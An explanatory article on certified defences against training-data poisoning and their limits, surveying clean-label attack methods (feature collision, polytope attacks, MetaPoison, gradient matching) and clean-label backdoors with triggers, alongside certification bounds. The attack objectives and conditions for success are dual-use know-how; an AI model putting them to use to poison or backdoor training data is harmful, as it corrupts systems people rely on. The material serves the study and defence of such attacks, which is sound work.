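# Certified defences against data poisoning and their limits against clean-label attacks

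## What data poisoning is and what a certificate promises

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model make mistakes. Much of that data, such as product reviews, uploaded pictures and emails that users have marked as spam, comes from strangers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, observed that an attacker can get bad data into a system trained on user data by opening a user account. A certified defence is a training or prediction method with a proof, called a certificate, that no attack within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of harm.

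### The game and its rules

Steinhardt and colleagues describe poisoning as a game between an attacker and a learner. The attacker sees n clean examples and adds up to εn of their own, where ε is a fraction such as 0.03. The learner trains on the mixture without knowing which examples the attacker added, and is then tested on new inputs. An example the attacker inserts or alters is called a poison, and the limit on what the attacker may do is called the poisoning budget.

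The attacker in this game knows the clean data and the learner's algorithm. This assumption is reasonable because a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details of a system, and security that depends on secrecy has a poor reputation. It also makes the proof more useful, since a guarantee against this attacker holds against one who knows less.

Suppose an image classifier learns from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs. The collection has 50,000 labelled images for training, 5,000 in each of ten classes, and another 10,000 for testing. An attacker might interfere with the training data in several ways, and a threat model specifies which ones are allowed.

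The attacker may insert pictures, with any labels they like, or get existing ones deleted. The usual measure of the damage is the symmetric difference, the number of examples that are in one training set but not the other. For a clean set D and a poisoned set D′ it is

d(D, D′) = |(D ∖ D′) ∪ (D′ ∖ D)|.

Deleting three pictures and inserting four gives a symmetric difference of seven. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count a picture with altered content or a changed label as two, because the attacker has in effect removed the original and inserted the changed version. A budget of ten therefore covers ten inserted pictures but only five altered ones. Other papers count differently. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), for example, counts a modified example as one, so a reader has to convert its budgets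 before comparing them with Levine and Feizi's.

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes labels but not pictures, for example by relabelling 100 "cat" pictures as "dog". The budget is the number of changed labels.

Bounded alteration limits both the number of changes and the size of each one. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) let the attacker alter up to n examples, moving each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Here ε is the largest change to any one pixel value, not the fraction in the game above. Setting ε to zero leaves only label flips, while setting ν to zero gives a clean-label attack, in which a slightly altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat and keeps the label "cat".

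The limit on alteration can apply to each picture separately or to all of them together. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) limits the total change across all pictures. Under that rule, an attacker who alters 500 pictures equally can change each one by only a five-hundredth of the total, whereas under the rule of Sosnin and colleagues the attacker could change each one by the full ε.

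A backdoor attack alters the test input as well as the training data. The attacker adds a pattern called the trigger, perhaps a small yellow square in one corner, to some training pictures and later adds it to a picture they want the model to get wrong. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, limit four things: the number of altered training examples, the change to each example's input, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The attacker cannot insert or delete training examples, so even this rather general model does not cover someone who only uploads extra pictures.

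These threat models overlap, so a certificate against one kind of attack can also cover another. A proof against arbitrary insertions and deletions also covers clean-label poisoning, with each altered picture counting as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. But a proof against label flips doesn't cover clean-label poisoning, because it holds only if every picture is unaltered.

### Many mistakes or one

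An attacker's goal is separate from the capabilities that a threat model specifies. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy, which the model's owner has a fair chance of noticing. A targeted attack aims to change the model's behaviour on one chosen test input and leave the rest unchanged, which makes it harder to detect, as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) notes. As an example of an ordinary motive, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, describe a company that depends on a recommendation engine and wants it to favour the company's product or hurt a particular competitor.

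Targeting is also harder to defend against. The attacker can spend the whole budget on one picture, while the learner, who does not know which picture it is, has to protect all of them. Write err(D′, x) for the error on test input x of a model trained on D′: 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The worst that an untargeted attack can do is

max over D′ of [ average over x of err(D′, x) ],

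and the worst that targeted attacks can do is

average over x of [ max over D′ of err(D′, x) ].

The two quantities differ only in the order of "max" and "average", but the targeted one is never smaller and can be far larger, because the attacker chooses a new poisoned set for each x. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) showed in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, however much data there is, can in the worst case push the expected error under targeted attack towards 100%. If the number of examples the attacker controls grows more slowly than the training set, any class of models that is learnable without an attack is still learnable under one, with certificates.

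### A promise about the average and a promise about one picture

A distributional certificate bounds the untargeted quantity. For some number B, it promises that

average over x of err(D′, x) ≤ B, for every D′ within the budget.

The same definition works if err is replaced with a loss, a graded measure of error. Steinhardt and colleagues obtained a bound of this type for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The bound was 7% error, and it relied on assumptions about the data and an idealised outlier filter.

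A pointwise certificate concerns a single test input. Write f(D, x) for the label that the model gives to x after training on D. A pointwise certificate at x with budget r promises that

f(D′, x) = f(D, x), for every D′ with d(D, D′) ≤ r.

Other measures of distance can replace d. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) introduced certificates of this kind for poisoning and measured distance by the number of changed labels. They argued for such certificates because a guarantee about a population does little to reassure an individual. Someone who applies for a loan or for parole wants to know that nobody has tampered with their own result.

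The distributional promise does not imply the pointwise one. Suppose the image classifier had a certified error of at most 7% on its 10,000 test pictures. The bound permits up to 700 mistakes on any of the pictures, so a particular picture the attacker cares about may be among them. Fifteen different poisoned training sets, each causing errors on a different batch of 700, would be enough to affect every test picture without any of the sets breaking the bound.

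Pointwise certificates do imply a bound on overall accuracy, at least on a fixed test set. If 60% of the test pictures are correct and each has a certificate for budget r, then no single attack within r can push accuracy on that test set below 60%. The true worst-case accuracy may be higher. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, give the example of two test pictures and an attacker whose budget is enough to cause an error on either but not both. Neither picture can have a pointwise certificate, yet accuracy never falls below 50%. They also measured the gap on CIFAR-10 for a budget of one insertion or deletion. For one defence, 67.85% of test pictures were correct with a pointwise certificate, while accuracy under the worst single attack was provably at least 68.79%. That gap is small, but computing the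 second figure takes a lot of computation, and they tried only that smallest budget.

### Reading a curve of certified accuracy

The certified radius of a test input is the largest budget for which its pointwise certificate holds. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius is at least that budget. This definition follows Levine and Feizi; Wang and colleagues call the same share the "certified fraction" and use "certified accuracy" for the bound on the average. The attacker can use the full budget separately against each test input.

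Papers usually plot certified accuracy against budget. The figures below, from Wang and colleagues, are for Deep Partition Aggregation on CIFAR-10. This defence splits the training data among separate models, here either 50 or 250, and combines their predictions by vote.

| Budget (symmetric difference) | Certified accuracy, 50 models | Certified accuracy, 250 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.15% | 55.84% |
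| 10 | 46.44% | 44.31% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 34.01% |
| 30 | 0% | 25.81% |
| 50 | 0% | 13.55% |

The curve starts at the model's accuracy without an attack and never rises as the budget grows. With 50 models and a budget of ten, 46.44% of the test pictures are classified correctly and provably stay correct. The other 53.56% consists of 29.85% that the model gets wrong even without an attack and 23.71% that it gets right but that have no certificate at that budget. The drop between two budgets is the share of pictures whose radius lies between them. Certified accuracy for the 50-model version is 58.07% at a budget of five, so 11.63% of the pictures have a radius from five to nine.

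The two zeros arise because, as Levine and Feizi observe, the radius can be at most half the number of voters, which is 25 for 50 models. The curves cross somewhere between ten and twenty poisons. Someone who expects only a handful would therefore choose 50 models, and someone who fears thirty would choose 250 and have to accept their much lower starting accuracy.

A budget of ten on the horizontal axis means ten inserted pictures or five altered ones, which is 0.02% or 0.01% of the training set. A single axis is a simplification when the attacker can change several things at once. Rose and Oprea therefore study a robustness region, the set of all combinations of their four limits under which the prediction does not change, because tolerating larger changes to each picture may mean tolerating fewer changed pictures.

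### What a certificate leaves out

A pointwise certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. In Gao and colleagues' definition, a certifying learner outputs a label and a budget, and the budget must be valid whether or not the label is right. Balcan and colleagues point out that a learner which ignores its training data and always answers "negative" has a perfect certificate for every input against any amount of poison, yet is wrong on every positive case. This is why certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, and why a certified radius means little without an accuracy figure.

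Balcan and colleagues construct learners that output a label together with a level η, and the label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the data. This guarantee requires the extra assumption that some rule in a known class classifies every clean example perfectly, which nobody can check for photographs.

A certificate also doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticise certificates against altered test inputs for this reason, since an input that an attacker has already tampered with can have a certificate too. With poisoning the situation is a little better. The owner of a deployed model computes the radius from the data at hand, which may already contain poison. If the radius is ten and the poisoned set differs from the clean one by at most ten examples, the certificate covers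 the clean set, and the model would have given the same answer without the attack. But the owner has to assume that the difference is at most ten, because the certificate doesn't measure how much poison is present. A radius of ten guarantees nothing if the attacker has inserted eleven pictures.

The other conditions are easier to overlook. A limit on the change to each pixel does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture, since a small rotation can change many pixel values by a lot. Sosnin and colleagues' certificates hold for one random seed, which fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Some certificates hold only with high probability, and Wang and colleagues warn that the chance of at least one false guarantee grows as a deployed system answers more queries.

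Failure to certify a prediction does not prove that an attack could change it. Sosnin and colleagues call a method sound if every guarantee it gives is valid, and complete if it finds a guarantee wherever one exists. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so a prediction with a certified radius of three might withstand thirty poisoned examples.

### Why not just test the defence?

Another way to evaluate a defence is to run every known attack against it. A successful attack puts an upper limit on how robust the prediction can be, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that there are too many possible attacks for a series of failures to be strong evidence of robustness. In the running example, there are nearly 10⁵⁰ ways to flip exactly ten labels, and changing pixels allows even more attacks.

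Defences against altered test inputs have a poor record too. Cullen and colleagues recount that training on attacked examples countered single-step attacks until researchers devised multi-step attacks, and that the next defence, defensive distillation, was later broken as well. Each defence had worked against the attacks that its designers tried. Testing is still useful, since it can expose a weak defence with little effort and show how far a certified radius falls short of the true breaking point. But it cannot show that a defence holds for every D′, as the definition of a certificate requires.

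A proof has to cover all those poisoned sets without training a model on each. A common method is randomised smoothing, which researchers first used against altered test inputs and which Rosenfeld and colleagues applied to training data. The idea is to make many copies of the training set, add random noise to each (by flipping a few labels, for instance), train a model on every copy and take a majority vote. An attacker who changes a handful of labels barely changes the noisy copies as a group, because the random flips largely mask the deliberate ones. The attack can therefore shift the share of votes for each answer only slightly, and a defender can calculate a limit on that shift without knowing which labels the attacker chose. If the winning answer's lead is too large for a shift within that limit to overturn, it wins under every attack within the budget.

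## How clean-label attacks change a model without changing a label

The easiest way to make a classifier get one chosen picture wrong is to put that picture into the training set with the wrong label. Deep networks can fit almost any training data, so the model will usually learn the false label. But anyone who looks at the picture will see that the label is wrong. A clean-label attacker does not control the labels and makes only small changes to the inputs. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer could get poisons into the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation that uses it.

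Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to label one particular picture of a bird as a dog. That picture is not in the training set, and every training picture labelled "dog" shows a dog, so it is not obvious that the attack can work.

### The two-level problem

Call the bird the target, x_t, and call the wrong label y_adv. The attacker controls P of the N training pictures, usually ones that belong to the class y_adv, and adds a small change δᵢ to each. Write F(x, θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, state the attacker's problem in this form:

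choose δ to minimise ℓ( F(x_t, θ(δ)), y_adv ),

where θ(δ) minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( F(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ), yᵢ ).

No pixel may change by more than ε, on a scale from 0 to 255, and δᵢ is zero for pictures the attacker doesn't control. The first line is the adversarial loss, which is low when the trained model gives the target the wrong label. The attacker can affect this loss only through the learned parameters, θ(δ). The second line is ordinary training with correct labels.

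An exact solution requires knowing how each pixel of each poison affects the final parameters, so the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training run. Researchers have done this for simple models such as logistic regression. It is intractable for a deep network, whose training may take 100,000 steps, so every attack below solves an easier problem instead.

### Feature collision

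The first successful shortcut exploited transfer learning, in which the learner adapts a network that someone else trained on a large dataset to a new task. In the simplest version, the learner freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), its features, and the last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in feature space. Many learners start from the same few public networks, so an attacker may well know f.

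Shafahi and colleagues start from a base picture b, say of a dog, and a target t, say of a fish. They compute the poison

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms can be small at once because f is highly non-linear, so two pictures that look quite different can have nearly the same features.

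A clean model would put this poison on the fish side of the boundary. Because the poison is labelled "dog", training rotates the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target ends up on the dog side too, because it lies at almost the same point in feature space and isn't in the training set, so nothing in the loss keeps it on the fish side.

In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues trained the last layer of InceptionV3, a public image network, on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poison image. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while overall accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by only 0.2% on average. The decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. They acknowledge that the task favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable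 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it was certain to fit the poison too.

A single poison fails when the learner retrains all the layers, because the early layers adjust until the poison's features are back among those of the base class, while the target's features stay where they were. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this with 50 poisons made from different base pictures, each blended with a faint copy of the target at 30% opacity. A small network could not separate all 50 from the target, and training pulled the target's features into the base class while the boundary hardly moved. With a bird as the target and dogs as the poisons, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. The training was end-to-end but began from pretrained weights, so it was still a form of fine-tuning.

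### Surrounding the target

Feature collision depends on knowing f. Two networks have different feature spaces even if trained on the same images, so a poison that coincides with the target in one may be far from it in the other. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) therefore placed several poisons around the target instead of on top of it. Their attack, Convex Polytope, is named after the solid shape whose corners are the poisons' features.

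It rests on a small theorem. Every linear classifier that gives all k poisons a certain label will also give the target that label if, and only if,

f(x_t) = Σⱼ cⱼ f(xⱼ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cⱼ = 1.

The condition means that the target lies inside the shape. The region that a linear classifier assigns to one class has flat sides and no dents, so if it contains all the corners it contains everything between them. If the target lies outside the shape, some flat boundary separates it from all the poisons. The attacker can't see the learner's network, so they train m substitute networks f₁, …, f_m and minimise

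Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x_t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(x_t)‖²

over both the poisons and the weights cᵢⱼ, within the limit on pixel changes.

Zhu and colleagues altered five ship pictures, 1% of a 500-picture fine-tuning set, to make the model classify a chosen frog as a ship. They used 18 substitute networks and allowed pixel changes of about 25 out of 255. When the learner retrained only the last layer, their Convex Polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of eight architectures, two of which were not among the substitutes. The success rate of feature collision never rose above 50%. When the learner retrained every layer, Convex Polytope almost always failed until the attackers surrounded the target in the features of several layers at once. That raised success above 60% on the architectures used as substitutes, but GoogLeNet, which was not a substitute, remained very hard to poison.

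Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bullseye Polytope* that the optimisation stops pushing the target inwards once it is just inside the shape. A target so close to the edge can easily fall outside it in a network the attacker has not seen. They fixed every weight at 1/k, which pushes the target towards the centre. Average success rose by 7.44% when the learner retrained the last layer and by 26.75% when the learner retrained everything. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation, so ten poisons took seven minutes to make instead of ten hours.

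### Looking a few steps ahead

All three attacks need a feature extractor that already exists and will not change much. A learner who starts from random parameters has none. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the two-level problem and approximated it. They simulate two steps of the learner's training on the poisoned data,

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀), θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁),

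where α is the step size and L_train the training loss. They then measure the adversarial loss at θ₂, work out how each poison's pixels affected it, and adjust the pixels to lower it.

Poisons made for one network at one moment of training worked badly on others. Averaging over 24 networks at different stages of training, and restarting each from new random parameters when it reached the end, fixed this. These poisons steer the learner's parameters towards the attacker's goal from many points in training. They are not near the target in feature space, so they cannot work by feature collision.

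In fine-tuning, MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. When models were trained from scratch, it succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. These attacks poisoned 1% of the data, changed pixel values by up to 8 and shifted colours slightly. Feature collision had a 0% success rate under the same conditions. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training settings. More than 15% of attacks succeeded with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

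The drawback is the computation required, which Geiping and colleagues calculated as equal to nearly 9,000 passes through the training data for one set of poisons. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures, they estimated that this would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor.

### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* avoids simulating the training run. A network trains by gradient descent: at each step it computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves its parameters the opposite way. If the mislabelled target were in the training set, it would contribute the gradient

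g_adv = ∇_θ ℓ( F(x_t, θ), y_adv ).

The attacker can't put it there. But they can alter the P poisons until their combined gradient,

g_poison = Σᵢ ∇_θ ℓ( F(xᵢ + δᵢ, θ), yᵢ ),

points the same way. The quantity to minimise is

B(δ) = 1 − ⟨g_adv, g_poison⟩ / ( ‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖ ).

The measure is 0 when the two gradients have the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. It ignores the gradients' size, which varies too much during training for the attacker to match. Calculating it requires one trained network and the poisons, but not the rest of the training set.

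After a training step of small size α along the full gradient g_train, the adversarial loss changes by roughly −α⟨g_adv, g_train⟩. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step lowers both the training loss and the adversarial loss. Enough such steps move the target across the decision boundary, even though the target is not in the training data. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned, training approaches a point where the gradient of the adversarial loss is zero.

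The theorem assumes that the gradients stay aligned, which is doubtful because the attacker aligns them for one set of parameters and training passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment in ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network. It stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but on clean data it turned negative after an early phase. Even if the alignment lasts, the adversarial loss can flatten out without becoming low, so the theorem explains the attack but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds.

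Gradient matching was tested on CIFAR-10 with poisons for ten targets and eight networks trained from scratch on each poisoned set. With 1% of the data poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16, it succeeded in 90% of runs on ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison, 3.75% for the Bullseye objective and 1.25% for feature collision. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the data with changes of at most 8 fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of runs, and the poisons took less than four hours to make on one processor. The attack was less successful on Cloud AutoML, even with changes of up to 32. For a single target, the wrong label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but ranked first in only one.

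### Why the attacks are fragile

Most of these success rates were measured under conditions the attackers chose. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original experiments, then changed one condition at a time, running 100 trials for each result.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 92% | 88% |
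| Standard training methods | 51% | 12% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target picture flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

"Standard training methods" here means normalised data, the usual form of gradient descent, and augmentation, which is random cropping and flipping of the training pictures. (For Convex Polytope, the paper's main text gives 19% in this condition and its appendix 12%.) Augmentation weakens the attack because the network never trains on exactly the pixels that the attacker computed. An attacker who expects augmentation can recover much of the lost success. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, augmentation cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%, but applying random crops and flips while making the poisons raised it back to 91.25%.

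An unknown architecture is harder for the attacker to get around. Zhu and colleagues designed Convex Polytope for that case, yet it does badly in the table, where the attacker made the poisons with one network instead of 18. Using more substitute networks helps an attacker who can guess the likely architectures. Gradient-matching poisons made with ResNet-18 fooled VGG11, an older design, only 8% of the time, and Geiping and colleagues raised this to 35% by using six networks of three types, including VGG11.

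The choice of target also affects how often an attack succeeds. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded 70% of the time against the aeroplanes that their model classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% for random ones. Flipping the target picture changes it less than taking a new photograph of the same object would, yet it defeats most of the poisons in the table. This is a problem for someone who wants a camera to misidentify their car, because they can't choose the exact frame. Aghakhani and colleagues addressed this by making poisons from several photographs of one object. The poisons worked on 49.56% of unseen photographs of it, though only in the easier setting where the learner retrains just the last layer.

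The share of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attacker's strength. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that share at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%, while that of Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26%.

They then built a common benchmark, with pixel changes of at most 8 and random targets. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the learner retrained only the last layer of a network known to the attacker, and 8.5% of the time when the network was unknown. When the learner trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, *Witches' Brew* succeeded 26% of the time and every other attack less than 3%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope did better than *Witches' Brew* against training from scratch, at 44% to 32%, but those figures rest on only 25 trials. The ranking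 of the attacks depends on the setting, and a low score for one attack is weak evidence of how another will perform.

Some supposedly clean-label poisons are visibly altered. The original feature-collision formula penalises changes to the base picture but sets no firm limit on them, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show a picture of a cat that it made unrecognisable. The standard is even vaguer for text, which has no equivalent of a small change in pixel values. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring how often people would give a poison a different label. That is expensive, so attackers try to make the change hard to notice, for example by swapping synonyms or rephrasing sentences.

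How much data an attacker could alter in practice is uncertain. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. Poisoning a tenth of one class in a 1,000-class collection would affect only 0.01% of the data. But *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites evidence that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million web images, by buying expired domains. *SAGE* still uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its representative targeted attacks, so these methods from 2018 to 2020 remain a working standard for testing defences.

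### Clean-label backdoors

Much of the recent work concerns backdoors, in which the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input. A clean-label attacker can poison only examples that already belong to the class they want the model to predict. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, explain that this is harder than changing labels because the content of such an example already fits its label, so a model can learn the label without using the trigger. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues (2018) first alters each picture to make its true class harder for a trained network to recognise, then adds a small patch that is easier to learn. The hidden-trigger attack uses feature collision to give ordinary-looking pictures the features of a picture with the patch, so the patch never appears in the training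 data. Sleeper Agent uses gradient matching for a similar purpose. The older backdoors are as fragile as the attacks without triggers. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, normalisation and augmentation cut the label-consistent attack's success rate from 86% to 1%. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives a fixed trigger pattern from a formula, so the attacker no longer has to train a substitute network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that its attack, Grond, succeeded more often when it could change labels, but that the label-changing version was less robust against defences.

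## Bounding the worst training loss an attacker can cause

Steinhardt and colleagues obtained their bound for telling 1s from 7s with a method for defenders who first delete outliers, which are training examples that look unlike the rest of their class, and then train a simple model on what is left. The method gives a distributional certificate, a limit on average test loss. The same calculation also produces an attack, so the defender can check how far the limit exceeds the damage this attack does.

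### Filtering and then training

In the simplest case there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the model is linear. It consists of a list of weights θ, and its prediction is the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩, the sum of the input's features multiplied by the weights. Training minimises the hinge loss,

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩).

A model trained this way is a support vector machine (SVM). The hinge loss is zero for an example that the model classifies correctly with some margin. For a misclassified example, it is at least 1 and grows the further the example lies on the wrong side. The loss is also convex in θ, or bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest.

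Because the hinge loss has no maximum, a single poison that lies far enough from the other data can sometimes change the model by any amount. The filter prevents this by keeping only the examples in a feasible set F. Steinhardt and colleagues used two filters. Write μ_y for the centre of class y, meaning the average of its inputs, and μ_z for the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps an example (x, y) if

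‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

and the slab filter keeps it if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_z⟩| ≤ s_y,

where r_y and s_y are thresholds that the defender chooses. The sphere filter treats all directions alike. The slab filter looks only at the line through the two centres and measures how far along it the example lies from its own centre. A picture of a 7 with the label "1" lies near the wrong end of that line, so the slab filter is likely to delete it even if the sphere is large enough to include it.

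### From test loss to the minimax loss

The attacker chooses the poisons D_p to maximise the trained model's test loss. Steinhardt and colleagues replace this two-level problem with an easier one in three steps. In what follows, D_c is the set of n clean examples and L(θ; S) is the total loss on a set S.

The first step replaces the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data, (1/n)L(θ; D_c). The two can differ if the model overfits, but if the defender limits the size of the weights to ρ, the difference is at most roughly ρ√(log(1/δ)/n), with probability 1 − δ. This limit holds for all permitted weights at once, so the attacker can't exceed it by causing the model to learn unusual ones.

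The second step adds the loss on the poisons. No loss is negative, so

(1/n)L(θ; D_c) ≤ (1/n)L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

This inequality always holds, though it is loose when the model fits the poisons badly.

The third step assumes that the filter removes only poisons. A real filter removes some clean examples too, but this makes little difference unless the filter is so strict that it removes important ones.

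After these steps, the defender's training minimises the same quantity that the attacker is trying to maximise. The worst test loss is therefore at most approximately

M = max over D_p in F of [ min over θ of (1/n)L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) ],

which Steinhardt and colleagues call the minimax loss. The certificate is approximate because the first and third steps are approximations.

In M, the attacker moves first and the defender trains on the result. Suppose the defender had to fix θ first and the attacker could respond to it. That can only help the attacker, so swapping the order gives an upper bound: M is at most the minimum over θ of

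U(θ) = (1/n)L(θ; D_c) + ε × [ max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y) ].

The second term contains only one example because, once θ is fixed, each poison adds its own loss to the total independently of the others. The attacker therefore does best by adding εn copies of the feasible example with the largest loss, and dividing by n leaves ε times that loss. This reduces the search over every possible poisoned set to a search for one example, which is a standard optimisation problem for an SVM with these filters.

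Suppose the weights θ have an average clean loss of 0.05, the worst feasible example has a loss of 1.5 under them, and the attacker can add 10% poison. Then U(θ) = 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.20. Training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the combined data, and θ has a loss of at most 0.20 on that data whatever the poisons are, so the trained model's loss cannot exceed 0.20, even if its weights differ from θ. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is also at most about 20%. Any θ gives a valid bound, so the remaining task is to find one that gives a low bound.

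### A bound and an attack from one calculation

The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeats a loop εn times. Each time, it finds the feasible example with the largest loss under the current weights, calculates U(θ), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that example. The lowest U(θ) it calculates is the upper bound, U*. The εn examples it finds form an attack.

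Training on the clean data plus this attack gives a model θ̃. Since M is the loss under the worst possible attack, this particular attack cannot exceed it:

(1/n)L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) ≤ M ≤ U*.

The gap between the two ends depends on the algorithm's regret, a measure from the theory of online learning, in which a learner must choose θ in each round before finding out that round's loss. Regret is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single θ chosen in hindsight. In this case the loss in each round is U(θ), the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the latest worst example. Averaged over all the rounds, those worst examples are exactly the poisons in the attack, so the best θ in hindsight is the model that the defender would get by training on the attacked data. It follows that

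U* − (1/n)L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) ≤ Regret(εn) / (εn).

With a suitable step size, the right-hand side shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn), so a hundred times as many poisons reduce it about tenfold. When the gap is small, the attack is nearly the best possible at raising the combined training loss, and no better analysis could lower the bound on M by much. But the regret bound doesn't cover the difference between M and the worst test loss, which only experiments can check.

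### Experiments with the true class centres

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centres, which an attacker cannot move. Nobody has these in practice, but an attack that gets past a filter built on them would suggest that real filters are vulnerable too. The team used 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST and the Dogfish dataset, which has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from the InceptionV3 network.

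With 30% added poison, the certified bounds on error were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish, and no attack tested pushed the error above 4% on either. Except at very small budgets, the SVM fitted the poisons almost perfectly, so the second step in the derivation loosened the bound only slightly. The algorithm's attack could put poisons anywhere in F, but it put most of them close to a single point on the edge. It did more damage than two simpler attacks, one that copied clean examples with the opposite label and one that moved poisons by gradient ascent on the test loss.

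The results for text were much worse. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 training reviews, with one feature for each of 89,527 words. Adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the poisons had to pass a filter based on the true centres. Most of those words have little to do with whether a review is favourable, so they don't move the two classes further apart, but they give the attacker many more directions in which to place poisons.

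The bound is also looser for text. Word counts must be whole numbers, but the bound is easier to compute if they can take any value. Ignoring the restriction enlarges F, which can raise the bound but never lower it. The attacker still has to round the poisons to get valid texts, which weakens the attack. Steinhardt and colleagues found a fairly large gap between the bound and the loss the attack caused on IMDB and on Enron, a set of 4,137 training emails for spam detection.

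### When the attacker moves the filter

A real defender has to estimate the centres from training data that includes the poisoned points. F then depends on the attack, and each poisoned point affects whether the others pass the filter, so copies of one worst example may no longer be the best attack. For a two-class SVM, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the attacker needs at most four distinct points against any fixed θ, which keeps the calculation manageable. But the proof that the bound and the attack nearly match no longer applies, because a mixture of two attacks that each pass the filter may not pass it.

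The digit dataset was still safe with up to 5% poisoned data, where the worst-case training loss was 0.12. With 30% poisoned data, the attack raised the test error on the digits from 1% to 40%, far above the 7% bound for the filter that uses the true centres. It raised the test error on Dogfish from 1% to 22%.

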